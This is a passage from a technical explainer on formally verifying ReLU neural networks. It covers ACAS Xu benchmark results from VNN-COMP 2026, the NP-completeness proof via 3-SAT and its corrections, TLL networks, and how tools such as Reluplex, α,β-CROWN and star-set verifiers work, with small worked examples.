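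The right advice differs between encounters, so even a perfect network will have small robust regions around points near a boundary between two kinds of advice. Katz and colleagues therefore say that people need to set an acceptable δ separately for each point. We also can't infer much about the other 44 networks from five points on one network.

Larger regions took much longer to check. At point 5, Reluplex took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. The team could prove global robustness only for smaller networks.

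### The same networks in 2026

The ACAS Xu benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 has 186 instances, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all of them. The property holds in 139 instances and is false in 47.

The 2017 experiments covered 171 property-network pairs. The benchmark has 15 more because it runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, as the Reluplex team did in later work. Properties 5 to 10 still apply to one network each.

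The instances in the results list are numbered, but their properties aren't named. The pattern fits a list that goes through the properties in order and, within each of the first four, through the networks from N_{1,1} to N_{5,9}. The 2026 columns in the table above are based on the assumption that the list follows this order.

On that reading, 11 of the 47 violations come from the 15 new combinations. Properties 3 and 4 fail on exactly the three networks that the original study left out, N_{1,7}, N_{1,8} and N_{1,9}. These networks cover cases where the aircraft will stay separated in height for at least another 60 seconds and the previous advice was clear-of-conflict. Continuing to advise clear-of-conflict may be reasonable there, even with an intruder straight ahead, so the 47 violations should not all be assumed to be faults.

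Property 7 is now known to be false. N_{1,9} advises a strong turn for at least one input, even though the aircraft have 100 seconds before they lose vertical separation. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, but only six of the 13 tools found one. NeuralSAT and nnenum each settled 183 of the 186 instances, and this was one of the three that each left unsettled.

The benchmark uses the original networks, so the violation of property 8 is still present. α,β-CROWN found it in about a third of a second, while Reluplex took 11 hours.

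Property 1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four where Reluplex timed out. PyRAT took between 1 and 3 seconds for each, or a little over a minute in total, not counting the time to start the program. Property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, took PyRAT about 10 seconds. PyRAT's slowest proof in the benchmark took 25 seconds. The two tools ran on different hardware, so the difference in times doesn't measure the improvement in methods alone.

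One verdict seems to have changed. In 2017, property 2 was found to hold on one of the 36 networks tested, but in 2026 it was found to hold on two of them, N_{3,3} and N_{4,2}. At least five tools proved it on each. Neither paper explains the difference. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic that didn't guarantee correct answers, so it may have reported a mistaken counterexample. Alternatively, the two versions of the property, or of the network files, may differ slightly.

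Two ACAS Xu benchmarks use the new file format. Four tools found violations in all 50 instances of monotonic_acasxu, while α,β-CROWN proved 46 instances of isomorphic_acasxu and found violations in the other four. The properties have no published descriptions, so it is hard to say whether any of these violations matter. An ACAS Xu score has no obvious reason to rise or fall steadily as an aircraft gets closer or faster, so failures of monotonicity may be harmless.

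SuperSimple, the basic tool that tries to prove properties without splitting them into cases, gives some idea of how difficult the ACAS Xu properties still are. It proved 54 of the 139 true instances, including many of the comparisons between five scores. But it could not prove property 1, which limits a single score to 1,500, on any of the 45 networks.

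## How hard is it to check a limit on one output?

In the worst case, checking an upper limit on a single output is as hard as solving an arbitrary logic puzzle. Splitting a box property into separate limits gives the verifier simpler checks, but each one can still be very hard. The difficulty depends on the network's structure and number of inputs. The tool Fast BATLLNN can check limits much faster for one special design, the two-level lattice network.

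### What NP-complete means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all the others.

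A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true-or-false values for a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and each literal is a variable or its negation.

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, using a reduction that translates 3-SAT formulas into networks. Their reduction puts conditions on several outputs, but a variation needs only an upper limit on one output.

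### Turning a formula into a network

Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). If the variable A has the input a, then the literal "A" has the value a and "not A" has the value 1 − a. The value of a clause is

1 − ReLU(1 − (sum of its three literals))

If at least one literal is true, the sum is at least 1, so the ReLU returns 0 and the clause has the value 1. If all three are false, the clause has the value 0. The clause values therefore add up to the number of true clauses when every input is 0 or 1.

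The difficulty is that the input region also contains fractions. At a = 0.5, both "A" and "not A" are half true, which could make a contradictory formula look satisfiable. The network therefore needs a penalty for fractions:

penalty(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1)

This equals x when x is at most 0.5, and 1 − x when x is larger. In other words, it is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so on [0, 1] it is zero only at the two ends. For a formula with n clauses, the output is

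y = (sum of clause values) − K × (sum of penalties), with K greater than 3n

K has to be this large so that rounding fractional inputs to the nearer of 0 and 1 always increases y. An input that moves by a distance d changes each of its literals by d. The formula has 3n literals, so the clause values can fall by at most 3n times the total distance moved. Rounding also removes the penalties, which adds K times the same distance to y. This is more than the clause values can fall, because K is greater than 3n.

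The maximum of y therefore occurs where all the inputs are 0 or 1, and there y is the number of true clauses. This maximum is n if the formula is satisfiable and at most n − 1 otherwise, so the limit y ≤ n − 0.5 holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast method for checking every such limit would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Here is a formula with two clauses:

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or not C)

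With K = 7, some inputs give these values:

| a | b | c | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Sum of penalties | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −8.5 |

The limit is y ≤ 1.5, and the second row violates it. That counterexample is also a solution to the formula, with A true and B and C false.

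The contradiction "A and not A" can be written as (A or A or A) and (not A or not A or not A). At a = 0 and a = 1, one clause is true and y = 1. At a = 0.5, both clauses have the value 1, but the penalty lowers y to 2 − 3.5 = −1.5. The output never exceeds 1, so the limit of 1.5 holds.

Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is finding a violation, since nobody knows a way to give a short proof for every limit that holds.

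### The mistake in the 2017 proof

Katz and colleagues also needed to exclude fractions. They chose a small number ε and added an extra output for each input x:

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

The proof requires this output to lie between 0 and ε, and states that this happens only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. But if ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are max(0, −0.4), so the output is 0, which meets the condition. For any ε up to 0.5, every x from 0 to 1 meets it. With this proof's network, the contradiction "A and not A" would therefore appear satisfiable, because a = 0.5 gives both clauses the value 1 and passes the check.

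Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out the error and replaced the expression with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

This is zero only at 0 and 1. It is the penalty used above with its sign reversed. Katz and colleagues repaired the same step slightly differently in an extended version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange found a second gap, in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. The 2017 proof uses the counterexample itself as the short proof of a "yes", but doesn't show that a short counterexample always exists. A counterexample is a list of real numbers, which might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active. Given this list, the query becomes a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which computers can solve in polynomial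 time. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of their paper, shows that this also fills the original gap, because a solvable linear program always has a solution with few enough digits to serve as a short proof.

The original conclusion was therefore correct, and Sälzer and Lange strengthened it. They proved that the problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer, one output and separate limits on each input and output. It also remains hard if the weights and biases are restricted to zero, one positive number and one negative number. Their one-output network lacks the factor K, which creates a gap between n − 1 and n so that an ordinary limit can separate the two cases. Instead, the network's output cannot exceed half the number of variables, and the query is whether it reaches exactly that value.

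The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number is fixed, so is the number of active-or-inactive patterns to try, and the problem takes only polynomial time.

### Using formulas to test verifiers

The SAT ReLU benchmark, whose two-output networks were described earlier, uses this kind of reduction to look for bugs in verifiers. Each formula is known in advance to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable, so a wrong answer is easy to spot. The random formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, and each network has one hidden layer.

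Ladner and colleagues report that four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, settled all 100 instances in VNN-COMP 2026. Several others were much better at finding counterexamples than at proving that none existed. NNV and n2v each found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable instances but proved none of the other 50 unsatisfiable. ACT also found all 50 counterexamples and completed one proof. CORA received 1 penalty, SuperSimple 14 and Agate 42 for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

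The hardness proof concerns how worst-case difficulty grows with problem size, so these results don't contradict it. Formulas with 100 variables are small for modern SAT solvers.

### A network design that makes limits easier

A two-level lattice (TLL) network is a ReLU network built to calculate maximums and minimums of linear functions. It has N linear functions, ℓ_1 to ℓ_N, and M groups of them, s_1 to s_M. The network takes the smallest value in each group and outputs the largest of these:

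f(x) = max over j of (min over i in s_j of ℓ_i(x))

For example, with one input between −2 and 2, a network could have two groups:

f(x) = max(min(x + 1, 1 − x), x − 1)

Suppose the upper limit is 1.5. The maximum exceeds 1.5 only if some group's minimum does, and a group's minimum exceeds 1.5 only if every function in the group does. In the first group, this would require both x > 0.5 and x < −0.5, which is impossible. In the second, it would require x > 2.5, which is outside the input region. So the limit holds. Checking each group takes one linear program, plus some extra work to handle values exactly at the limit.

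A lower limit is harder to check. The output falls below −0.5 only if every group contains at least one function below −0.5 at the same input, so the verifier has to choose a function from each group. Choosing x + 1 from the first group and x − 1 from the second requires x < −1.5 and x < 0.5. Both hold at x = −1.8, where the output is −0.8, so the limit fails. This example has two combinations, but 64 groups of two functions would have 2^64 combinations, about 18 billion billion.

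Checking a lower limit has the same form as 3-SAT, because the output breaks the limit only if every group contains at least one function below it, just as a formula is true only if every clause contains at least one true literal. We can turn any 3-SAT formula into a TLL network by making each clause a group, in which "A" becomes the function 1 − a and "not A" becomes a. The output can fall below 0.5 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Checking lower limits on TLL networks is therefore NP-hard if the number of inputs can grow, whereas checking upper limits takes polynomial time.

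### How Fast BATLLNN checks a lower limit

Ferlez and colleagues use geometry to avoid listing all the combinations. For each linear function, the input values where it equals the limit form a boundary, which is a point if there is one input variable, a line if there are two, and a hyperplane in general. These boundaries divide the input space into regions. Within a region, each function stays either above or below the limit, so the tool can check one region at a time.

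In the example, the boundaries at −1.5, 0.5 and 1.5 give four regions. Between −2 and −1.5, x + 1 and x − 1 are both below −0.5, so each group has a function below the limit and the tool has found a violation.

The paper's pseudocode uses a different test from its formula. The pseudocode skips a region if any function below the limit is missing from any group. In the example, it would skip the region between −2 and −1.5 and miss the violation, so implementations should follow the formula.

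With 64 functions and two inputs, there are at most 2,081 regions, far fewer than 2^64 combinations. But the maximum grows quickly with the number of inputs, and with 15 it is over 100 trillion.

If n is the number of inputs and LP is the time needed to solve one linear program, the worst-case running times are roughly proportional to

upper limit: M × N × LP

lower limit: M × N^(n+3) × LP / n!

An earlier algorithm by Ferlez and Shoukry can check any linear inequality over the outputs of a TLL network, but its bound contains N^(2n+3). For two inputs and 64 linear functions, the tool's smaller exponent alone reduces the bound by a factor of 64², or 4,096. This improvement depends on decoupling, which lets the tool compare a fixed limit with each linear function separately.

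### The experiments

Ferlez and colleagues compared Fast BATLLNN with three general-purpose verifiers on 240 TLL networks. Each network had two inputs, one output and between 8 and 64 linear functions, and each property was a random upper or lower limit. Each tool had 300 seconds per property. The last two columns show how many times faster Fast BATLLNN was on average.

| Tool | Properties settled | Speed-up with 4 cores | Speed-up with 24 cores |
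|---|---|---|---|
| Fast BATLLNN | 240 | – | – |
| nnenum | 193 | 960 | 435 |
| PeregriNN | 186 | 1,000 | 500 |
| α,β-CROWN | 153 | 1,800 | 1,370 |

With four cores, Fast BATLLNN needed 17 seconds for all 240 properties, but the comparison put the general-purpose tools at a disadvantage because most of them couldn't read the natural form of a TLL network. The researchers had to convert each network into a much larger one with many zero weights, a conversion they describe as highly suboptimal. Some of the speed-up therefore comes from giving Fast BATLLNN a better description of the network.

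Two other experiments tested the tool on larger problems. In one, the networks had 64 functions, 64 groups and between 1 and 30 inputs. The typical running time increased with the number of inputs, but the tool didn't time out on any property. This is much better than the worst-case bound suggests. One reason is that the tool can stop as soon as it finds a violation. The researchers also suspect that beyond a certain number of inputs, their method of generating random networks stopped producing harder problems.

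In the other experiment, the researchers kept 15 inputs and increased the number of functions and groups from 16 to 512. Timeouts generally became more common as the networks grew. The largest networks were an exception, probably because they ran out of memory when sampling these networks' outputs and chose the limits from the output ranges of smaller networks instead.

### What the speed costs

Fast BATLLNN handles only TLL networks and only requirements that keep the outputs inside a box. It would need changes to prove that outputs stay out of an unsafe box. Its team says in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that it could compete on only one benchmark, TLLVerifyBench. Fast BATLLNN can't check the ACAS Xu networks as they are, even for property 1, which only sets an upper limit on one score.

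A TLL network can represent any function that a ReLU network can, so an engineer could in principle convert an ordinary network before checking it. But Ferlez and Shoukry warn that the result may be far too large. A TLL network has to store every distinct linear function that appears in its output, and in some deep networks the number of these functions grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Because upper limits are easy to check after conversion, the hardness proof also implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can convert every network unless one exists for 3-SAT. Ferlez and colleagues suggest designing controllers as TLL networks from the start.

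General-purpose tools can now handle many of these networks too. VNN-COMP 2026 used 32 instances from TLLVerifyBench, and Fast BATLLNN did not take part. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT settled all 32, proving 20 limits and finding violations of the other 12. SobolBox gave the same answers, although its method doesn't guarantee them. nnenum settled only 14 instances, and n2v found all 12 violations but proved none of the limits. The networks were again in the inefficient converted form, in which the largest has 67 million parameters. They all have just two inputs, so the results don't show how well general-purpose tools would do on TLL networks with 15 or 30.

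## How do verifiers answer the query?

A typical verifier searches for a counterexample, calculates bounds on the outputs, and splits the query into smaller cases if those bounds are too loose. Verifiers differ mainly in how they describe the values each node can take. Some use separate ranges, some linear formulas, and others whole sets of points.

The small network is enough to show the differences. It takes an input x in [−1, 1]. Its hidden nodes are h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), and its outputs are y1 = h1 + h2 and y2 = h1 − h2. The main query is again whether y1 can exceed 1.5, and the correct answer is UNSAT.

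### Interval propagation

Interval propagation is the simple layer-by-layer method described earlier. It adds two ranges by adding their lower ends together and their upper ends together. It applies a ReLU to a range by applying it to both ends.

| Value | Calculated range | True range |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| h2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| y1 = h1 + h2 | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |
| y2 = h1 − h2 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |

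The range for y2 is exact, but the upper limit of 2 for y1 is too loose to prove that y1 ≤ 1.5. Computing separate ranges for h1 and h2 ignores the fact that both depend on the same x. Kern and colleagues call this the dependency problem. It gets worse in deep networks, because each layer starts from ranges that may already be too wide.

Splitting the input range at x = 0 solves the problem here. For x in [−1, 0], h1 is always 0 and h2 lies in [0, 1], so y1 lies in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], h2 is always 0 and h1 lies in [0, 1], so y1 again lies in [0, 1]. Since y1 cannot exceed 1.5 in either half, the query is UNSAT.

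The position of the split matters. If we split at 0.6 instead, the left piece is [−1, 0.6], where h1 can reach 0.6 and h2 can reach 1. The calculated limit on y1 is then 1.6, and the verifier has to split again.

Interval propagation suits box properties because one pass gives a lower and an upper bound for every output. For a comparison such as y2 ≤ y1, a tool should first merge the subtraction y2 − y1 into the output layer, as described earlier.

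### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

Linear bound propagation reduces the dependency problem by describing each node with formulas in x instead of two numbers. The only difficulty is the ReLUs. A ReLU is unstable if the sum it receives, z, can be either positive or negative in the input region. If z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

This is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For l = −1 and u = 1, it gives

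h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding these cancels the x:

y1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

This proves y1 ≤ 1.5 without a split. It also gives the exact maximum, which interval propagation missed.

Cancellation can help even when some inputs remain. In an example from Kern and colleagues, the inputs x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, and two nodes have these upper bounds:

0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 and 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 + 1

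The next node adds the two values and subtracts 0.5. Each bound can reach 2, so adding the two maximums gives an upper limit of 2 + 2 − 0.5 = 3.5. Adding the formulas first cancels x2 and leaves x1 + 1.5, which is at most 2.5.

Lower limits need a lower line for each ReLU, and here there is a choice. ReLU(z) is never less than 0 and never less than z, so h ≥ αz is true for any slope α from 0 to 1. For the small network's second output, this gives

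y2 = h1 − h2 ≥ αx − (1 − x)/2

The right-hand side is lowest at x = −1, where it equals −1 − α. With α = 0, the lower limit is −1, which is exact. With α = 1, it is −2, so the verifier could not prove that y2 ≥ −1.5.

Kern and colleagues use a common rule that sets the slope to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less space between the upper and lower lines. When l = −1 and u = 1, both leave the same space, and the rule as they write it picks 1, which gives the worse limit for y2. The rule treats each ReLU separately, so it can't account for how the rest of the network uses that ReLU's output.

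Sometimes neither 0 nor 1 is a good slope. Another way to calculate |x| is 2 × ReLU(x) − x, which has the lower bound (2α − 1)x for a slope of α. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a minimum of −1, while a slope of 0.5 gives the true minimum, 0.

Verifiers therefore optimise the slopes. α-CROWN, a method used in several leading tools, repeatedly adjusts them to tighten the final bound. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop at any time without risk of proving a false property. Poor slopes may still leave the bound too loose to prove a true one.

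Once a tool has a linear formula for an output, it can easily find the formula's minimum over a box by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient to its upper limit. A box property needs one such calculation for each limit. To check y2 ≤ y1, the tool needs a formula for y1 − y2. If it calculates separate formulas for y1 and y2 and then subtracts them, it can prove only that y1 − y2 ≥ −0.5, even with the best slopes. If it merges the output layers first, the difference is 2 × h2, and a slope of 0 gives the exact limit, 0.

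Some dependency remains even with linear formulas, because a later node may combine the upper and lower lines of the same ReLU, though the ReLU's true value can't be on both at once. Kern and colleagues reduce this by treating some hidden nodes as new variables, so that those nodes' contributions can cancel later. On the first four ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of 60 seconds per query, their tool settled 178 of 180 queries in 53 seconds. Without the new variables, it settled 169 in 1,391 seconds.

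### Branch and bound

If the limits are too loose to settle the query, a complete verifier splits the query into parts and calculates new limits for each, a method called branch and bound. It discards a part once that part's limits rule out a violation, and otherwise splits it further. It stops with UNSAT when no parts remain, or with SAT as soon as it finds a real counterexample.

Verifiers commonly split in two ways. They can cut the range of an input, as we did at x = 0, which works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 2^5 = 32 boxes, but halving the range of each pixel in a small 784-pixel image would give 2^784. Verifiers can also choose an unstable ReLU and treat its active and inactive cases separately. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for small problems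 and ReLUs for larger networks.

The choice of which input to split greatly affects the running time. Some tools split the input with the widest range, but that input may have little effect on how loose the limits are. Kern and colleagues instead estimate how much each split would tighten the ranges at unstable ReLUs, and choose the input with the greatest total effect. Without this method, their tool took 346 seconds instead of 53 and settled one fewer query.

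Two simple entrants in VNN-COMP 2026 show how useful splitting can be. Agate uses interval propagation, which is much cruder than SuperSimple's linear bounds, but it splits the inputs and SuperSimple doesn't. On the ACAS Xu networks, Agate proved 85 true properties, compared with SuperSimple's 54. The comparison probably favours Agate because these networks have only five inputs.

Splitting on a ReLU creates a problem for linear bounds. Suppose a verifier takes the case where h1 is active, so that h1 = x. This case covers only x ≥ 0, where y2 is never negative. Using the upper line for h2 gives

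y2 ≥ x − (1 − x)/2 = 1.5x − 0.5

If the tool then takes the minimum over the whole range [−1, 1], the limit is −2. That is worse than the −1 it could prove without splitting, because the calculation has ignored the condition x ≥ 0. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural network controllers, describes this weakness and how β-CROWN corrects it. β-CROWN includes the condition in the bound, multiplied by a number β that is at least zero:

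y2 ≥ 1.5x − 0.5 − βx

The new bound is valid because x is at least zero in this case, so subtracting βx can't raise the right-hand side. With β = 1.5, the x term cancels and the lower limit becomes −0.5. Tools optimise β together with the slopes α.

With one input, cutting the range to [0, 1] would be simpler. But in most networks, the sum that a ReLU receives depends on many inputs. The condition that this sum is positive cuts the input box at an angle, so the remaining region isn't a box. The β method can use the condition without describing that region.

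The cost of branch and bound depends on how many ReLUs are unstable, and two networks that compute the same function can differ in this. For x in [1, 2], ReLU(x) is always active and needs no split. The following expression has the same value but contains two unstable ReLUs:

1.5 + ReLU(x − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − x)

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen used this idea to create a competition benchmark called ReluSplitter. It rewrites networks from earlier benchmarks so that they still compute the same function but are harder to verify.

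### Reluplex: repairing broken ReLUs

Reluplex, developed by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy linear equations and limits. Simplex starts with values that may break some limits and corrects them one at a time, adjusting other values to keep the equations true. It can't handle ReLUs, because they aren't linear. Reluplex handles them by allowing a ReLU's output value to temporarily not match its input during the search, then repairing the mismatch later.

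The example network has one input, two hidden nodes and one output. According to the text, the output always equals the input, but the printed equations give |x|, the same function as y1. The two are equal in the example because x lies between 0 and 1. The query is whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1.

We can follow the steps using z1 = x and z2 = −x for the sums that the hidden nodes receive. All the values start at zero, and each row shows the values after one correction:

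| x | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y1 | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y1 is below 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y1 should equal h1 + h2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h1 should equal ReLU(z1) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z1 should equal x |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z2 should equal −x |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The last row is a solution, so the answer is SAT. Reluplex found it without having to fix in advance whether either ReLU was active. Simplex also gives each equation an error term, not shown in the table, that must return to zero. When the table shows a broken equation, that equation's error term is outside its limits.

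Reluplex can't prove that the query y1 > 1.5 is UNSAT through repairs alone. It would eventually have to split on a ReLU, which it does after five repairs to the same one. As in the earlier case analysis, y1 is at most 1 whether h1 is active or inactive, so both cases contradict y1 > 1.5.

Here, one split determines the state of both ReLUs. Katz and colleagues saw a similar effect in the ACAS Xu networks, where after Reluplex split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter ranges often determined the state of all the others. Reluplex can also undo several splits at once. If it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it can skip the remaining cases of the sixth, seventh and eighth.

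Reluplex treats box limits and comparisons in almost the same way. A limit on y1 applies to an existing variable. For y2 ≤ y1, the algorithm adds a variable for the difference, an equation that defines it, and a limit on it at zero.

In the 2017 comparison on eight queries, each with a threshold on one output, only Reluplex solved them all. Katz and colleagues say the SMT solvers did poorly because they don't support ReLUs directly and use exact arithmetic, which is slower. MathSAT took 34 minutes and 2.7 hours on the two queries it solved, while Reluplex took 8 seconds and 2 seconds. Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on all three queries that it solved. Since all eight answers were SAT, the comparison doesn't show how well the tools prove that no violation exists.

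NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, continues this line of work. It combines bounds with a method from modern SAT solvers, which learn from failed combinations of choices and avoid repeating them.

### α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, combines the methods above. CROWN is an earlier method for calculating linear bounds, α stands for the slopes, and β for the multipliers that represent ReLU splits. The tool calculates linear bounds, optimises them, and then uses branch and bound on whatever remains.

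Much of alpha-beta-CROWN's speed comes from graphics processors (GPUs). The calculations for different parts of a query have the same structure and don't depend on each other, so a GPU can do many at once. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that the verifier can process tens of thousands of parts simultaneously. They argue that methods based on SMT or mixed-integer programming usually scale poorly because these methods make little use of GPUs. On a GPU, processing thousands of parts with loose bounds can take less time than finding the best possible bound for a few, so a verifier may prefer a quick, approximate bound.

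α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every real output of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation don't. In the small network, h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 1], and interval propagation allows both to be 1. The inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 1 removes that point without removing anything the network can produce. For some smaller networks, the tool instead gives its bounds to a mixed-integer programming solver, where tight ranges allow smaller values for the large constant M.

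These components are not new. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists the same seven earlier methods and libraries for the tool as the 2026 report. They also let α,β-CROWN calculate bounds for functions other than ReLUs, such as sines and sigmoids.

A user can ask the tool for a box or for an answer to a specific question, and Li and colleagues give code for both. One command takes an input region and returns the box as a lower and an upper bound for each output, which the user can then compare with any required limits. Another checks a condition and returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A condition that compares two scores contains their difference, so the tool can use the whole calculation to tighten the bounds on that difference instead of on each score separately.

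### Reachable sets

Some verifiers calculate a set that contains all possible outputs, then check whether any point in it is unacceptable. A box is the simplest such set, but two other kinds of set keep more of the relationships between outputs.

A zonotope consists of a centre point plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. To represent an unstable ReLU, a tool places it between two parallel lines and adds a new number for its position between them. For the small network, this gives

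h1 = x/2 + 1/4 + e1/4

h2 = −x/2 + 1/4 + e2/4

Here e1 and e2 can each be any number between −1 and 1. Adding the two formulas gives y1 = 1/2 + (e1 + e2)/4, which lies in [0, 1], the exact range. Subtracting them gives y2 = x + (e1 − e2)/4, which lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. So this zonotope proves the limit on y1 without a split but is too loose to prove the limit on y2.

A star set also has a centre and directions, but the numbers that multiply the directions can be limited by any list of linear inequalities. It can therefore include all three lines that form a triangle around a ReLU: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line. Because both lower lines are included, the verifier doesn't have to choose a slope. However, finding the lowest or highest value of an output requires solving a linear program, which takes longer than evaluating a formula.

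The table shows the limits each method proves for x in [−1, 1] without splitting. The intervals and linear bounds in the last column use the merged output layer.

| Method | Upper limit on y1 | Lower limit on y2 | Lower limit on y1 − y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Zonotope | 1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Star set with triangles | 1 | −1 | 0 |
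| True value | 1 | −1 | 0 |

More complicated sets can give looser bounds than intervals. The zonotope gives a tighter bound on y1 but looser bounds on y2 and on the difference. Which set gives the tighter bound depends on which errors cancel.

Star sets can also give exact results if the verifier splits each set wherever a ReLU can change state, so that each resulting piece follows a single linear formula. For the small network, the pieces are the two line segments that form the V described earlier. The number of pieces can double with each unstable ReLU, so tools usually try faster approximations first. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, searches for counterexamples, then uses increasingly precise approximations, and computes exact sets only if necessary. Its documentation, verivital's *NNV*, covers both exact and approximate methods.

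Exact sets can show the full extent of a violation. If the requirement is y2 ≥ −0.5, most verifiers would return a single counterexample, such as x = −0.8. An exact analysis can return every counterexample, in this case all x with −1 ≤ x < −0.5, so an engineer can see that the violations cover a quarter of the input range.

Reachable sets are convenient when several properties share an input region, because the tool can calculate the set once and use it for every check. It finds the largest or smallest value of one output to check a box limit, or of the difference between two outputs to check a comparison. If the unwanted outputs form a polytope, it adds the polytope's inequalities to the set and checks whether any point remains.

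Many tools mix these methods. Stanley Bak's verifier *nnenum* combines three types of zonotope with star sets, and splits ReLUs on several processor cores at once. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, computes zonotopes on a GPU. It also works backwards from the property to enclose the inputs that could still be unsafe, so it can discard the rest.

### Searching for a counterexample

Verifiers that look for a counterexample before attempting a proof usually use projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from an input, calculates which small change would bring the output closest to a violation, and takes a step in that direction. If the step leaves the input region, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside it. It then repeats the process.

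Suppose the requirement is y2 ≥ −0.5, and the search starts at x = 0.4 with a step size of 0.3. Since y2 = x, the search reduces y2 by reducing x. It moves to 0.1, −0.2, −0.5 and then −0.8, where y2 violates the requirement.

A search can also get stuck. Suppose x is limited to [−0.5, 1] and y1 must not exceed 0.9. A search starting at x = −0.2 moves left, because that increases y1 = |x|, and stops at x = −0.5 with y1 = 0.5. It would have to pass through lower values of y1 to reach the violations near x = 1. Tools therefore use several random starting points. A third of the starting points in this range lead to x = −0.5, so the chance that ten random ones all fail is about 1 in 59,000.

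The search follows the output's gradient for a limit on one output, and the gradient of y2 − y1 for y2 ≤ y1. The search is harder when a counterexample has to meet several conditions at once. For example, a violation of ACAS Xu property 2 needs a clear-of-conflict score at least as high as all four others, and a step that raises it above one score may drop it below another. Kern and colleagues' tool similarly maximises a single score for property 1, but tries to reduce the violation of the whole set of inequalities for properties 2, 3 and 4.

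A verifier can also use the bounds to choose inputs to test. In the small network, the upper formula for y2 with a slope of 0 is (x + 1)/2, which is highest at x = 1, where y2 itself also reaches its maximum. Kern and colleagues test inputs of this kind with almost no extra computation, since the verifier has already identified them while calculating the bounds.

SuperSimple's results suggest that finding violations is usually much easier than proving that there are none. In the main track of the 2026 competition, it found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% of α,β-CROWN's total, but completed only 544 proofs, about 27% of α,β-CROWN's total. These figures may overstate how easy violations are to find, because nobody knows how many of the unsolved instances have one.

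### The 2026 ranking

The table gives the scores for the main track of VNN-COMP 2026. On each of the track's 24 benchmarks, the tool with the most points scored 100 and the others scored proportionally less, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | Linear bounds, branch and bound |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, branch and bound |
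| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | Zonotopes, branch and bound |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | SAT-style search with bounds |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | Star sets |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | Zonotopes, input and ReLU splitting |
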